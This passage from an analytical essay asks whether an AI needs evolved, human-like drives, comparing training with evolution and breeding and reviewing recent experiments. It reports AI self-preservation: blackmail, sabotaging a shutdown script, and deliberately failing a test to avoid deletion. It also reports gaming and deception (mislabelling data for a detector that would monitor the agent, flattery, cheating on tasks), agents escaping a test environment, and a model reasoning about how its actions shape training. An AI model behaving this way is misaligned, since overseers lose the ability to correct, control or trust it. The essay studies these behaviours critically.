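That may be correct, and it would matter a great deal to anyone asking whether machines have feelings. But the argument from relevance began with the need to ignore nearly everything, and a machine meets that need if it can narrow its options without caring about them. The patients show that human decisions depend on certain parts of the brain, but other kinds of decision-makers may not need an equivalent that feels the same.

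Jaeger defends the premise partly through his definition of general intelligence, which lists seven requirements, including reasoning, learning, common sense and "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". He argues that a system without a drive to preserve itself can't be an agent, and that without agency it can't have true general intelligence, though he allows that algorithms may outdo people at specific tasks. His definition, like Minai's, excludes a machine that can learn any trade but takes its goals from someone else.

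This definition marks a real difference between a bacterium and a chess program, and anyone may prefer it to Bakshi's broader one. But it makes the necessity claim true largely by definition, so we can no longer use the claim to predict what a machine without a living body will be unable to do.

Jaeger defends the necessity claim partly with predictions that could turn out to be wrong. He argues that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity or create new ways of representing a problem, and writes that a purely formal system has no double meanings. The prediction about ambiguity already looks doubtful, since language models can explain puns and ask what someone meant by an unclear request. Jaeger would call this mimicry. To defend the necessity claim without relying on the definition, he would need to identify a task at which the mimicry fails and a living body's needs would help.

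## Whether AI training or competition repeats human evolution

An AI might end up with a human-like goal system even if it could be intelligent without one, because training or competition might repeat the process that gave people their drives. Developers repeatedly adjust a network until it scores well, much as natural selection kept the animals that left the most offspring. Companies also select among AI products by copying some and abandoning others. If training or competition reliably instilled drives, general intelligence would be unlikely to arise without them.

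### Squirrels, sugar and flattery

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their 2025 book on a comparison between evolution and AI training. They explain it in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, using the example of a squirrel that buries nuts.

Squirrels bury nuts because ancestors with a slight urge to hide them survived more often, and the urge spread. Those ancestors couldn't reason about the coming winter, and a squirrel today isn't following a plan to leave descendants. The urge is crude. In the studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, squirrels failed to recover more than 70 per cent of their nuts, apparently because they forgot where they had put them. Beavers have a similar urge to plug holes when they hear running water, and they ignore a visible leak if an experimenter has silenced it.

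The argument about AI runs roughly as follows:

1. Selection for fitness produced animals that pursue proxies for fitness, such as sweetness.
2. It did so because small steps led to the proxies much more easily than to an understanding of fitness.
3. Gradient descent also works in small steps, and it strengthens whatever improves the score, whether or not that is what the developers had in mind.
4. So a trained AI will probably pursue proxies for what its developers wanted, and these will miss the target once the AI has new options.

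Their example of such a proxy is flattery. Training often rewarded chatbots for answers that pleased the user, and some came to flatter people even when it harmed them, as with users who were losing touch with reality. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on 1,000 conversations and rewards it whenever the user approves. In 980, the user approves of the answer that helps. In the other 20, the user approves of a flattering answer that doesn't help. An assistant that always tries to help earns 980 rewards and one that always tries to please earns 1,000, so training favours trying to please.

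The flattering assistant is less like the human taste for sugar than it seems. It does exactly what the reward favors, but not what the developer hoped the reward would measure. Someone who lives on ice cream fails to meet the criterion itself, because reproductive success shaped the taste for sugar. Flattery is therefore good evidence that developers can choose the wrong criterion, but it provides less evidence about whether a network will fail to meet the criterion they chose. Evolution is evidence that this second kind of failure can happen too.

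If the comparison holds, a trained AI would have a goal system somewhat like ours, made up of many separate impulses left over from whatever once earned reward. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that today's AIs are already acquiring such impulses, and that a superintelligence grown by gradient descent would inherit some of them. The impulses themselves would differ from ours, just as squirrels have an urge to bury acorns and people don't, though natural selection shaped both. An AI whose training rewarded pleasing answers and working software would acquire proxies for those, but not for keeping warm or feeding a baby, which it never had to do. So the comparison gives some support to the claim that an AI is likely to have the human kind of goal system, but not to the claim that it would want what people want.

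### A genome and a set of parameters

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect training to repeat evolution in detail, partly because the tasks differ. Human ancestors hunted, gathered, looked for mates and needed allies, while a language model predicts text and solves artificial problems. Yudkowsky and Soares think even raising AIs in a simulated tribe would almost certainly fail to produce anything like people. Evolution would probably give different results if it started again from jellyfish, and biologists are still guessing which pressures made humans the way they are.

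Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on how much information each process can store. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemical letters and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Everything selection contributed to the design of the human brain had to fit in that space, and selection added information slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares put the rate for human ancestors at a handful of bits per generation. If a handful means five, then the roughly 240,000 generations since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees added 1.2 million bits, or 150 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo.

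Gradient descent can put far more information into a model than natural selection can put into a genome, because it adjusts every parameter after each batch of text. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than a thousand times as much as the human genome. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that selection has one advantage, which is that it can produce quite different ways of building an organism, whereas gradient descent only sets the parameters of an architecture that engineers fixed beforehand.

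Genes can encode only a limited amount of information, which favours simple solutions. Yudkowsky and Soares think this helps explain why some people are sincerely honest. Seeming like a good friend was useful to our ancestors, but a complete guide to when one can safely betray a friend wouldn't fit into a few genes, and people had to look honest long before they were clever enough to judge which lies would succeed. Genes that made people actually care about their friends achieved the same effect more simply. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational habits instead, so an AI might learn to sound loyal in every situation its training covered without caring about anyone. Even when genes limit what can be encoded, selection doesn't reliably lead to kindness. Male lions, for example, routinely kill cubs fathered by other males.

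The same difference weakens the prediction that a trained AI will have many drives. A drive such as hunger is a compact way to produce suitable behaviour in an animal across thousands of situations. A learner that can store a vast number of separate habits has less need of one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that drives may well form anyway, because gradient descent still has some bias towards simple solutions, but the case for expecting them would be stronger if training had to fit everything into something as small as a genome.

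### Empathy as a shortcut

People often wince when they see a stranger drop a rock on his toe. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer what they call a decent guess at why. Human ancestors needed to predict one another, partly to find out who was about to betray them. Brains are very hard to predict, but the ancestors all had brains of the same design, so they could predict another person by pretending to be that person and noticing what thoughts came up. Imagining someone else's pain hurt a little, so it came to bother people when others suffered. Selection may later have reused this mechanism to let people think about themselves.

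An AI can't start by using its own brain as a template for understanding people, because it has no humanlike brain, no toes and no pain signals. It has to learn from scratch what makes people cry or laugh. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to a mind shut in a box that has to predict what two creatures will say next, based on trillions of examples of their conversation. The creatures are less similar to the mind than a jellyfish is. The mind could learn how they talk when they are drunk without getting drunk itself, and by the same reasoning, a language model could learn how friendly people talk without becoming friendly.

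Yudkowsky and Soares aren't sure that even evolved aliens would be kind. A species that was good at arithmetic before it lived in large groups might instinctively care about others in exact proportion to their relatedness, 50 per cent for one neighbour and 12.5 for another, and not at all about strangers. Human values also depend on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Christians' belief that God made everyone helped end most slavery, and they doubt that every cultural history would have led people to the same view. An AI trained on the same history as humans might react to it quite differently.

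This explains well why the ability to predict people doesn't automatically bring sympathy, but it is less convincing as a reason to think a language model would have none. The same network predicts what humans would say and produces the AI's own replies, so its model of people could influence its behaviour, much as the ancestor's pretence did. An AI that dealt mainly with copies of itself would also have the same shortcut our ancestors had, though any sympathy that resulted would be for other AIs.

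### Learning within a lifetime

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution is the wrong thing to compare with AI training. (The "sharp left turn" is a feared jump in an AI's abilities that its good behaviour would not keep up with.) The animals in one generation of a species together take many billions of learning steps, but everything they learned is lost when they die. The next generation inherits only a slight change in how common various traits are. In AI training, by contrast, each adjustment builds on the one before, as one day's learning builds on another in a person's life.

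Pope makes this point about abilities, but similar reasoning applies to goals. Selection shaped human wants only indirectly, by adjusting genes that set up a way of learning and some innate rewards. People then developed their wants through experience. Gradient descent directly changes the network that does the thinking, as learning changes a brain. There is also much more evidence about human learning than about human evolution. The human species evolved once, long ago, while billions of people have grown up with slightly different drives in different surroundings, and psychologists can observe them as they learn. Pope at one time gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight in predicting how an AI's goals would relate to its training, and evolution about 4 per cent. He later came to rely more on direct results from machine learning.

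The comparison with human learning leads to a less alarming forecast. People's values usually depend heavily on what they have found rewarding. A woman who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without them, however powerful she becomes. She also doesn't want reward for its own sake, and wouldn't press a button that gave her endless pleasure but killed her brother. An AI that learned like this would come to care about whatever accompanied reward in its training. Those values might not be quite what its developers wanted, but they would probably be recognisable.

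*The evolution argument sucks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that evolution was almost certain to fail to make people want genetic fitness. No genome of a reasonable size could ensure that a child grows up to want something so abstract, whatever the environment. An AI developer would face the same problem if they chose only a network's layout and a few settings for its learning, then hoped that the right goals would appear. Because developers adjust the whole network, the essay considers evolution's failure extremely weak evidence that they will fail too.

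Early humans had no concept of fitness, so selection could not attach a desire to it. A language model, by contrast, has read countless descriptions of helpful behaviour before it is rewarded for being helpful. That makes the intended goal easier to reach, but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, because a model can understand helpfulness without having it as a goal.

One commenter on the essay defended the underlying point without relying on evolution. The commenter argued that a good training score doesn't show how a network achieves it, so developers can't use it to predict what the network will do in unfamiliar situations, and that evolution is just one example of this. The defence is fair, but it makes the argument much more modest, because it gives a reason to be unsure what an AI will want, not to expect a collection of animal-like drives.

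Pope's comparison between AI training and human learning does not show that an AI will develop human goals, because people begin life with hunger, pain and social instincts that shape everything they learn afterwards, while a language model begins with random numbers. If the model learns as people do, its goals should resemble what its training rewarded, and they will be like human goals only as far as those rewards are like ours.

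### Breeders and designers

Other critics compare training to selective breeding. A breeder decides which animals mate and what conditions they live in, and developers likewise choose the text, the tasks and the reward. Nobody made such choices for early humans. Dogs are an encouraging example, because breeders have for centuries tended not to breed from those that bit people, and most breeds now seldom attack anyone. An AI shaped this way would have the tendencies its developers wanted, at least in the situations they thought to include.

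Drives produced by breeding can also misfire. Farmers bred border collies to herd sheep, and a collie with no sheep may try to herd children or cyclists. Breeding is cruder than gradient descent, because the breeder must wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent calculates which changes would help. The comparison is most useful for showing that someone chooses the target in AI training, as in breeding.

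Byrnes (2025), in *Sharp left turn discourse*, accepts evolution as proof that certain things *can* happen, but he thinks it differs too much from AI training to support detailed predictions. He prefers a comparison in which the genome corresponds to the program that engineers write, a person's lifetime to a training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained AI. Evolution would then correspond at most to an automatic search over a handful of the program's settings.

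Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev. A hundred thousand years ago, Ev sets out to make humans with high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweetness, each for a sensible reason. She tests them in Africa, corrects the design until they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds people who care intensely about tattoos or the position of Jupiter. Some take drugs to weaken the hunger she gave them, and others satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors.

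Ev's tests gave her little warning, because her humans behaved well in the world where she tested them and then built a different one. Byrnes expects developers to get similar surprises from an AI that can keep discovering new things on its own. He grants that developers can look inside a network and supervise it as it works. Ev did neither, and she was away for 100,000 years. But he doubts that testing beforehand could give much confidence about such an AI, because its goals might change as a person's do over decades.

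The story is more useful for understanding what could go wrong with drives than for predicting whether a machine will have them, because Ev herself added them. Nothing in the story suggests that drives would appear if designers left them out.

The four comparisons predict different things about an AI's goals:

| Comparison | What sets the target | What the AI would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Reproductive success, which no one chose | Many proxies that miss the target in ways that are hard to foresee |
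| Learning in one lifetime | Innate rewards and experience | Things like those that went along with reward in training |
| Selective breeding | The breeder | What the breeder favoured, with misfires in unfamiliar settings |
| Byrnes's designer | Drives the designer wrote | What the designer expected at first, then less and less so as the AI finds new options |

Any of these views could be partly right, because training has several stages and developers keep changing them. None of the views implies that an AI would develop hunger or romantic love.

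### Lewontin's conditions and selfish machines

Competition between AI products looks more like natural selection than training does, because it acts on a whole population. In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes or life: variation, differences in reproductive success, and inheritance.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI products meet all three conditions. The products differ in their abilities and instructions. Developers base new versions on old ones and imitate their rivals. Customers adopt some products far more widely than others. Hendrycks also argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish traits and will do so among AIs. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an AI to spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends anything.

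One of his examples compares an AI that is simple to switch off with one so entangled in a company's daily work that removing it would be a nuisance. Suppose companies run 1,000 AI agents, half of each sort. Every month they remove 10 per cent of the ones that are simple to switch off and 5 per cent of the entangled ones, and replace each with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. About 66 per cent of the agents will be entangled after a year, and about 79 per cent after two years, even if no one at any of the companies wants this.

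Selection among products can favour whatever makes a product hard to remove, and a desire to survive is only one of the traits that might do so. Plenty of old payroll software has no such desire but has stayed in use for decades because people are afraid to replace it.

Hendrycks also expects competition to weaken ethical restraint. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so a company that uses it may beat more careful rivals. Companies and armies would hand more and more decisions to AIs to keep up. The process could also be fast, because a new generation of software might take minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

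Altruism evolves in nature, mainly towards relatives and towards others who can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either kind would protect people from AIs more capable than they are. In a varied population, two exact copies of an AI have a relatedness of 1, so under Hamilton's rule selection would favour one helping the other whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost, but this reason for helping would not extend to people.

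Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun had already rejected this kind of forecast in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in our violent primate ancestors, but that intelligence doesn't produce that urge any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and their occasional fights are between males over females. They add that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

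The elephants are a good counterexample to the view that cleverness alone makes a creature want power. But the claim about natural selection covers only the past, while Hendrycks's argument is about what competition will do from now on. An AI could also protect itself without an instinct to do so. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) that an AI may work out that it has to survive to finish its task.

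### Domesticated machines

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer Hendrycks more directly. They accept that AI products may well meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that sheepdogs and cocker spaniels meet them too. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have many more puppies than others. But whether selection favours selfishness depends on who or what does the selecting, and people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient. An aggressive dog may leave no descendants because its owner has it put down.

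Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". The broad meaning covers any process that satisfies Lewontin's conditions, including dog breeding. The conclusion about selfishness requires a narrower meaning, in which nobody guides the process. AI development currently fits the narrow meaning badly, because people decide what to build, test and release, as they did with GPT-4 and GPT-5.

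They also use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest cases, changes are small and offspring inherit from only a few parents. AI developers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from any competitor whose work they can see, so one AI can inherit from many others. The more often developers do this, the less the process resembles the one that shaped animals.

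Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication isn't the same as safety. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for how well they kill. Nor does domestication guarantee that breeders get only the traits they want. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (Boudry, 2026) repeats the comparison and lists friendliness and obedience among the traits that people select in AI, then adds that in ChatGPT's case this has extended to obsequiousness. Chatbots came to flatter through the same kind of selection, because users liked the flattery.

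Hendrycks would reply that competition between companies leaves no one free to choose. Boudry and Friederich respond with the history of other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. Passengers avoid airlines they don't trust, and legal settlements after the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although some critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

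These examples show that competition needn't reward recklessness, provided that customers, courts and regulators punish it. That condition may be harder to meet for AI. A passenger on an unsafe plane is in danger herself, so she has a strong reason to choose a safer airline. A firm that uses a ruthless AI negotiator benefits from it, while the harm falls on the people it negotiates with. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that AI can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor, and that engineers understand reactors far better than they understand neural networks.

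They don't think this opacity makes the selection blind. Breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, and they still produced tame animals, though breeding has also occasionally produced a poisonous potato. This seems right up to a point. Developers can't select against a selfish tendency they can't see, but the tendency will become more common only if it also helps the AI get copied.

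Boudry and Friederich argue that deception can't explain how an AI became selfish, because an AI that hides its selfishness so that developers will keep copying it must already be selfish. Natural selection could explain this only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last without its developers ever noticing and responding. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. They accept that a deceptive AI could be a catastrophe for reasons other than evolved selfishness.

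### AIs that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, that of an AI that starts copying itself without supervision, as a computer virus does. They compare it to an animal that goes feral when it escapes and starts choosing its own mates. If such AIs competed for computing time and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to develop something like an animal's determination to survive, and they might fiercely resist anyone who tried to switch them off.

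Copying alone wouldn't be enough for a feral AI to evolve, because selection needs differences between copies. Cells make at most about one lasting error for every ten billion bases they copy, or roughly one error for every three copies of the human genome. A computer normally copies a file with no errors, which is why most computer viruses don't evolve. A feral AI would need some other source of variety. For example, it might keep learning after copying itself and pass on what it had learned, or it might edit its own program.

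Small simulations support the idea that drives can arise this way. In Ackley and Littman's 1991 program, for example, agents evolved an inborn liking for being near food, although nobody gave them a score. This is the closest thing to evidence that unsupervised competition would give machines drives, but the agents lived on a simple grid and had tiny networks.

Even then, the drives would suit the machines' own way of life. A feral AI would compete for processors, electricity and access to accounts, and might come to seek them eagerly. It could copy itself fully grown, without finding a mate or raising offspring, so selection would not obviously favor lust or parental tenderness. Its self-protection and hunger for resources would resemble human drives, but much of the rest of the human goal system might never develop.

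Boudry and Friederich add that a very intelligent AI might design its successors, including what they want, as engineers design aircraft, rather than leave them to chance. But foresight wouldn't end selection if many such AIs were competing. The ones that chose to make more successors would leave more of them, just as a religious community that encourages large families can grow without converting anybody.

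## What present AI systems show

Language models acquired their abilities without being bred for reproduction or having hunger and pain built into them. They therefore provide a test of the claim that an AI needs a goal system like the one evolution gave humans.

### Ability without evolved drives

Language models now do skilled work in many fields. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The best score had been about 5 per cent when the tier opened in July 2025. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the September Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 models had designed new proteins,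 and some showed evidence of binding to their targets in laboratory tests.

These results most weaken the same-origin version of the claim, that something like natural selection must have produced an AI's goals. Anyone who counts these models as generally intelligent has to reject that version or stretch "natural selection" to cover gradient descent. The results also weaken the same-architecture version, because developers didn't have to write in anything like hunger or fear, but it could still be true if training produced drives that nobody planned.

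The results provide less evidence about the same-goals version. Models usually express familiar human values, but developers train them to do so, so this is poor evidence that intelligence alone produces those values. The results don't count against the some-goals version, because GPT-6 Astra was working on problems that somebody had set, and a user's request can supply the ranking of outcomes that this version requires.

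Someone who thinks general intelligence requires a human-like goal system might deny that present models are generally intelligent. For example, a deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed, so unlike a person, it keeps what it learns on a job only in its notes or in the text it is working on. But this limitation would support their view only if adding a drive such as hunger would fix it, and a better way of storing what the model learns seems more likely to work.

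### Whether the models borrow human goals

Another reply, which fits Heylighen's account of language models, is that the models get their goals from humans, because they learned from text written by people who were hungry, curious and afraid. But a model may have learned from this text without acquiring the writers' desires.

Some later training also depends less on imitation. When developers reward a model for answers that pass a check, the model can find methods that no person wrote down, and the check does not involve hunger or fear.

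If a model had acquired the wants of the people who wrote its training text, it should keep them when its role or instructions change, just as a person still gets thirsty after changing jobs. If it has only learned how people with such wants talk and act, the behaviour should appear in some contexts and not in others.

### Drexler and Boudry on systems that want nothing

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expects self-preservation in AI systems to depend on context. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argues that self-preservation is basic to animals because their ancestors all survived long enough to reproduce. AI training instead selects parameters that do well on tasks. It doesn't reward a system for lasting longer, so a drive to survive shouldn't arise by default.

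Present AI systems usually show what Drexler calls "responsive agency", meaning that a model applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. An AI system also need not be a single lasting individual. One product may call on dozens of models for a few seconds each, and many copies of a system can share what each has learned. Knowledge carries over from one job to the next, but Drexler sees no use in adding a self that wants to continue existing.

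He also points out that instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on final goals. A model that answers a question about counting sand is not acting on a goal of counting sand, so instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect it to protect a count.

The title of Drexler's essay makes a stronger claim than the essay defends. He accepts that models learn ambition and self-protection from human writing and can act on them when the context prompts it. He adds that reinforcement learning and commercial pressure can also produce goal-directed behaviour. But he calls such agency contingent, meaning that it results from particular conditions and design choices, which developers could change. He calls an animal's drives foundational because survival and reproduction organise everything else about the animal.

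In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry draws on Drexler to separate two meanings of "goal". Boudry argues that evolved creatures have bundles of non-negotiable drives that hold in every context and go with a sense of self, while programs have narrow targets that depend on the context. Boudry writes that a language model will sit there "until the end of time" if nobody asks it anything.

Human drives are less rigid than this contrast suggests. People fast for Lent, and they usually stop looking for food once they have eaten. A clearer difference is that hunger returns without anyone prompting it, whereas a model usually gets its goal from a request.

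Boudry also denies that language models really deceive. In biology, a deceiver gains something at another's expense. Even a moth does this when its deceptive wing pattern helps its genes spread. After deployment, a model's future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone, so Boudry sees only the appearance of deception. During training, however, if a misleading answer earns a high score, gradient descent makes similar answers more likely.

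In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry observes that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. But a chess program has no information about the switch, and that could be why it doesn't resist, rather than the kind of goal it has. A better test would use a system that has this information and can act to prevent the shutdown.

### Persistence with a task

AI agents, models that use software tools over many steps, behave less like the chess program. One reader of *What Does AI Want?* objected that agents already pursue goals for short periods and will soon have fairly coherent goals over long periods. Another pointed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

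The agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. They kept trying when the direct route was closed, which is roughly what Soares means by wanting in a behaviourist sense. An agent that cared only about the test could have done the same, though the reader described this as functional self-preservation. The incident is much better evidence that the agents persisted with an assigned goal than that they had a drive of their own.

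Boudry also discusses a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to Séb Krier of Google. The group uses words such as "motivations" for AIs because they help predict behaviour. This is a good reason to use them, but it doesn't settle whether a motivation lasts beyond the task, which would change the predictions. An agent that wants only to finish a report should stop caring about its computer when the report is done.

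### Experiments on shutdown

Researchers have tested whether models try to avoid shutdown or replacement, and at least four explanations compete when one does. Each suggests a different way to reduce the behaviour:

| Explanation | What should reduce the behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model values its own survival | Making the loss to the model smaller |
| The model is trying to finish its task | Making sure the work can go on without it |
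| The instructions conflict | Stating clearly which one comes first |
| The model is imitating stories about threatened AIs | Removing cues from such stories |

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic had AI models manage the email of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair, and some models used the affair to blackmail the executive. In *Human Progress*, Boudry interprets this result as imitation. He points out that the scenario was full of hints, including colleagues who mourned the model's coming shutdown as if a friend were about to die.

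Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was a test. This may be evidence against imitation, since a story works equally well whether or not it is true. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign the model's opinion about the situation, and a model that was already playing the role of a threatened employee may have been more likely to call the situation real.

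In experiments by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, some models sabotaged a script that was going to shut them down before they had finished their work. Stronger instructions to allow shutdown reduced the sabotage for most models, as one would expect if conflicting instructions were part of the cause, but didn't eliminate it. Models that already resisted shutdown did so somewhat more often when told they would never run again.

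*SurvAIval* tests more of the explanations in one set-up. Zhang and colleagues wrote or reviewed 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, give up computing power or report its own fault. The agent first learns through its tools how the decision would affect it. Another model then judges the conversation, and fixed rules check the record of the agent's actions.

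Zhang and colleagues tested fifteen models in 6,944 runs. In 26.4 per cent of the runs, the agent did something to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. They call this self-preservation, whatever the reason for it. The category includes open protest, but in 70 per cent of the self-preservation cases the outcome the person needed never happened. Agents often promised to take a step and then didn't take it.

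Zhang and colleagues changed one feature of a scenario at a time. When an agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24 to 12 per cent. The share in which agents cited their own fate as a reason fell from 10 to 3 per cent, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12 per cent. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, the share citing the task fell to about 6 per cent and the share citing the agent's fate did not change.

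So concern for the task can't fully explain the agent's behavior. But the prospect of review had no significant effect on how often the agent blocked the outcome. An agent calculating how to survive would presumably resist more when it was less likely to get caught.

### Who bears the cost

The most informative comparisons keep the decision the same and change whether the agent stands to lose by it, much as Dickinson kept the lever and changed the value of the food. In one, an agent taking a short knowledge test deliberately gave wrong answers in 24 per cent of runs when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence. In another, agents labelled examples for a deception detector. They mislabelled deceptive examples in 21 per cent of cases when the detector would monitor the agents themselves, and in 7 per cent when it would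 monitor another agent or a human employee.

These differences are hard to explain by general carelessness, which should affect both halves of a comparison equally. They are the study's best evidence that some models act differently because a change affects *them*.

Other comparisons are evidence against a survival drive. Agents that had to uninstall themselves and delete their memory showed self-preservation in only 10 per cent of runs. The figure rose to 54 per cent when the memory also contained a free clinic's only copy of its notes. Agents resisted a cost cut in 51 per cent of runs when it would remove them, and in 64 per cent when it would remove an ordinary software tool. If 64 per cent is the rate at which agents defend anything useful, no special attachment to themselves is needed to explain the 51 per cent.

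Imitation could also explain the results of the knowledge test. A warning about deletion gives the agent a reason to protect itself and also makes the scenario more like a story about a threatened AI, so removing the warning removes both. Zhang and colleagues found that the results also depended on how plainly or dramatically a scenario described the consequences. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) similarly found that adding a line stressing the mission, the model's own value or its long-term interests made every model tested choose risky options more often.

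Training can also directly teach a model to argue for its own continuation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single answers in which an AI explains why its continued operation matters. In one, the AI answers "Are you alive?" by saying that it isn't alive biologically but that shutdown would lose unfinished work and accumulated context. The trained models then argued for their own continuation in conversations of up to eight turns. Their arguments resembled concern for survival, but the researchers had supplied examples of them in training.

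The differences between models also make an automatic survival drive unlikely. Self-preservation in *SurvAIval* ranged from 4 per cent of runs for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older and less capable Google model. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61 per cent, while the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. If intelligence automatically produced a survival drive, the more capable model in each pair should have resisted more. Haiku's rate overstates its resistance, because in 43 per cent of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which can be reasonable.

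These scenarios are artificial, and one model played all the human roles. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that the behaviour is real. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results outside the laboratory. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* notes that Anthropic had not seen the blackmail that occurred in its experiment happen in actual use.

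### GLM-5.3 and its future versions

Bostrom predicted that an intelligent agent would try to keep its present goals, and one recent model sometimes reasons along these lines. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report on their work at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. While reading records of routine tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might affect later training. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

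Nobody had asked for this reasoning, and the test scenarios mentioned neither training nor future models. It goes beyond the narrow targets that Boudry describes, because it concerned what sort of agent the model would become after the task. It is also a step towards a more worrying strategy, in which a model behaves well during training so that training does not change its real goals.

GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that this habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which models learned to reason about tests and what would earn reward. If so, it began as a way to score well. It also need not involve attachment to a self, just as a teacher can avoid setting a bad precedent for next year's class without wanting to teach that class.

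The examples show that a model can reason this way without prompting. Two people happened to notice them, so the examples don't show how often the reasoning occurs or how much it changes behaviour.

### Emotion-like representations

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with particular emotions and recorded the model's internal activity. Each emotion had a characteristic pattern of activity, which also appeared in other situations where a person might feel that emotion. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to blackmail someone or cheat on a programming task. Strengthening the pattern for calm made blackmail less likely.

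These patterns influence what the model does next, which is part of what emotions do in people. They give some support to a weak form of the same-architecture version, that an intelligence trained on human writing is likely to end up with something like emotions. A network without a representation of desperation would be bad at predicting what a desperate character will do.

These patterns resemble a human drive only to a limited extent. They mostly follow the emotion relevant to the passage the model is reading or writing, while a person's hunger lasts until she eats. The experiment also does not establish that the model feels anything. To show that the model's intelligence depends on these patterns, researchers would have to suppress them and find that it could no longer solve problems it had solved before.

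### What cheating rates reveal

If drives came with ability, the ablest models might be expected to share the same bad habits. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security company of that name launched in December 2026, allows a rough comparison. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Some of the results were:

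| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

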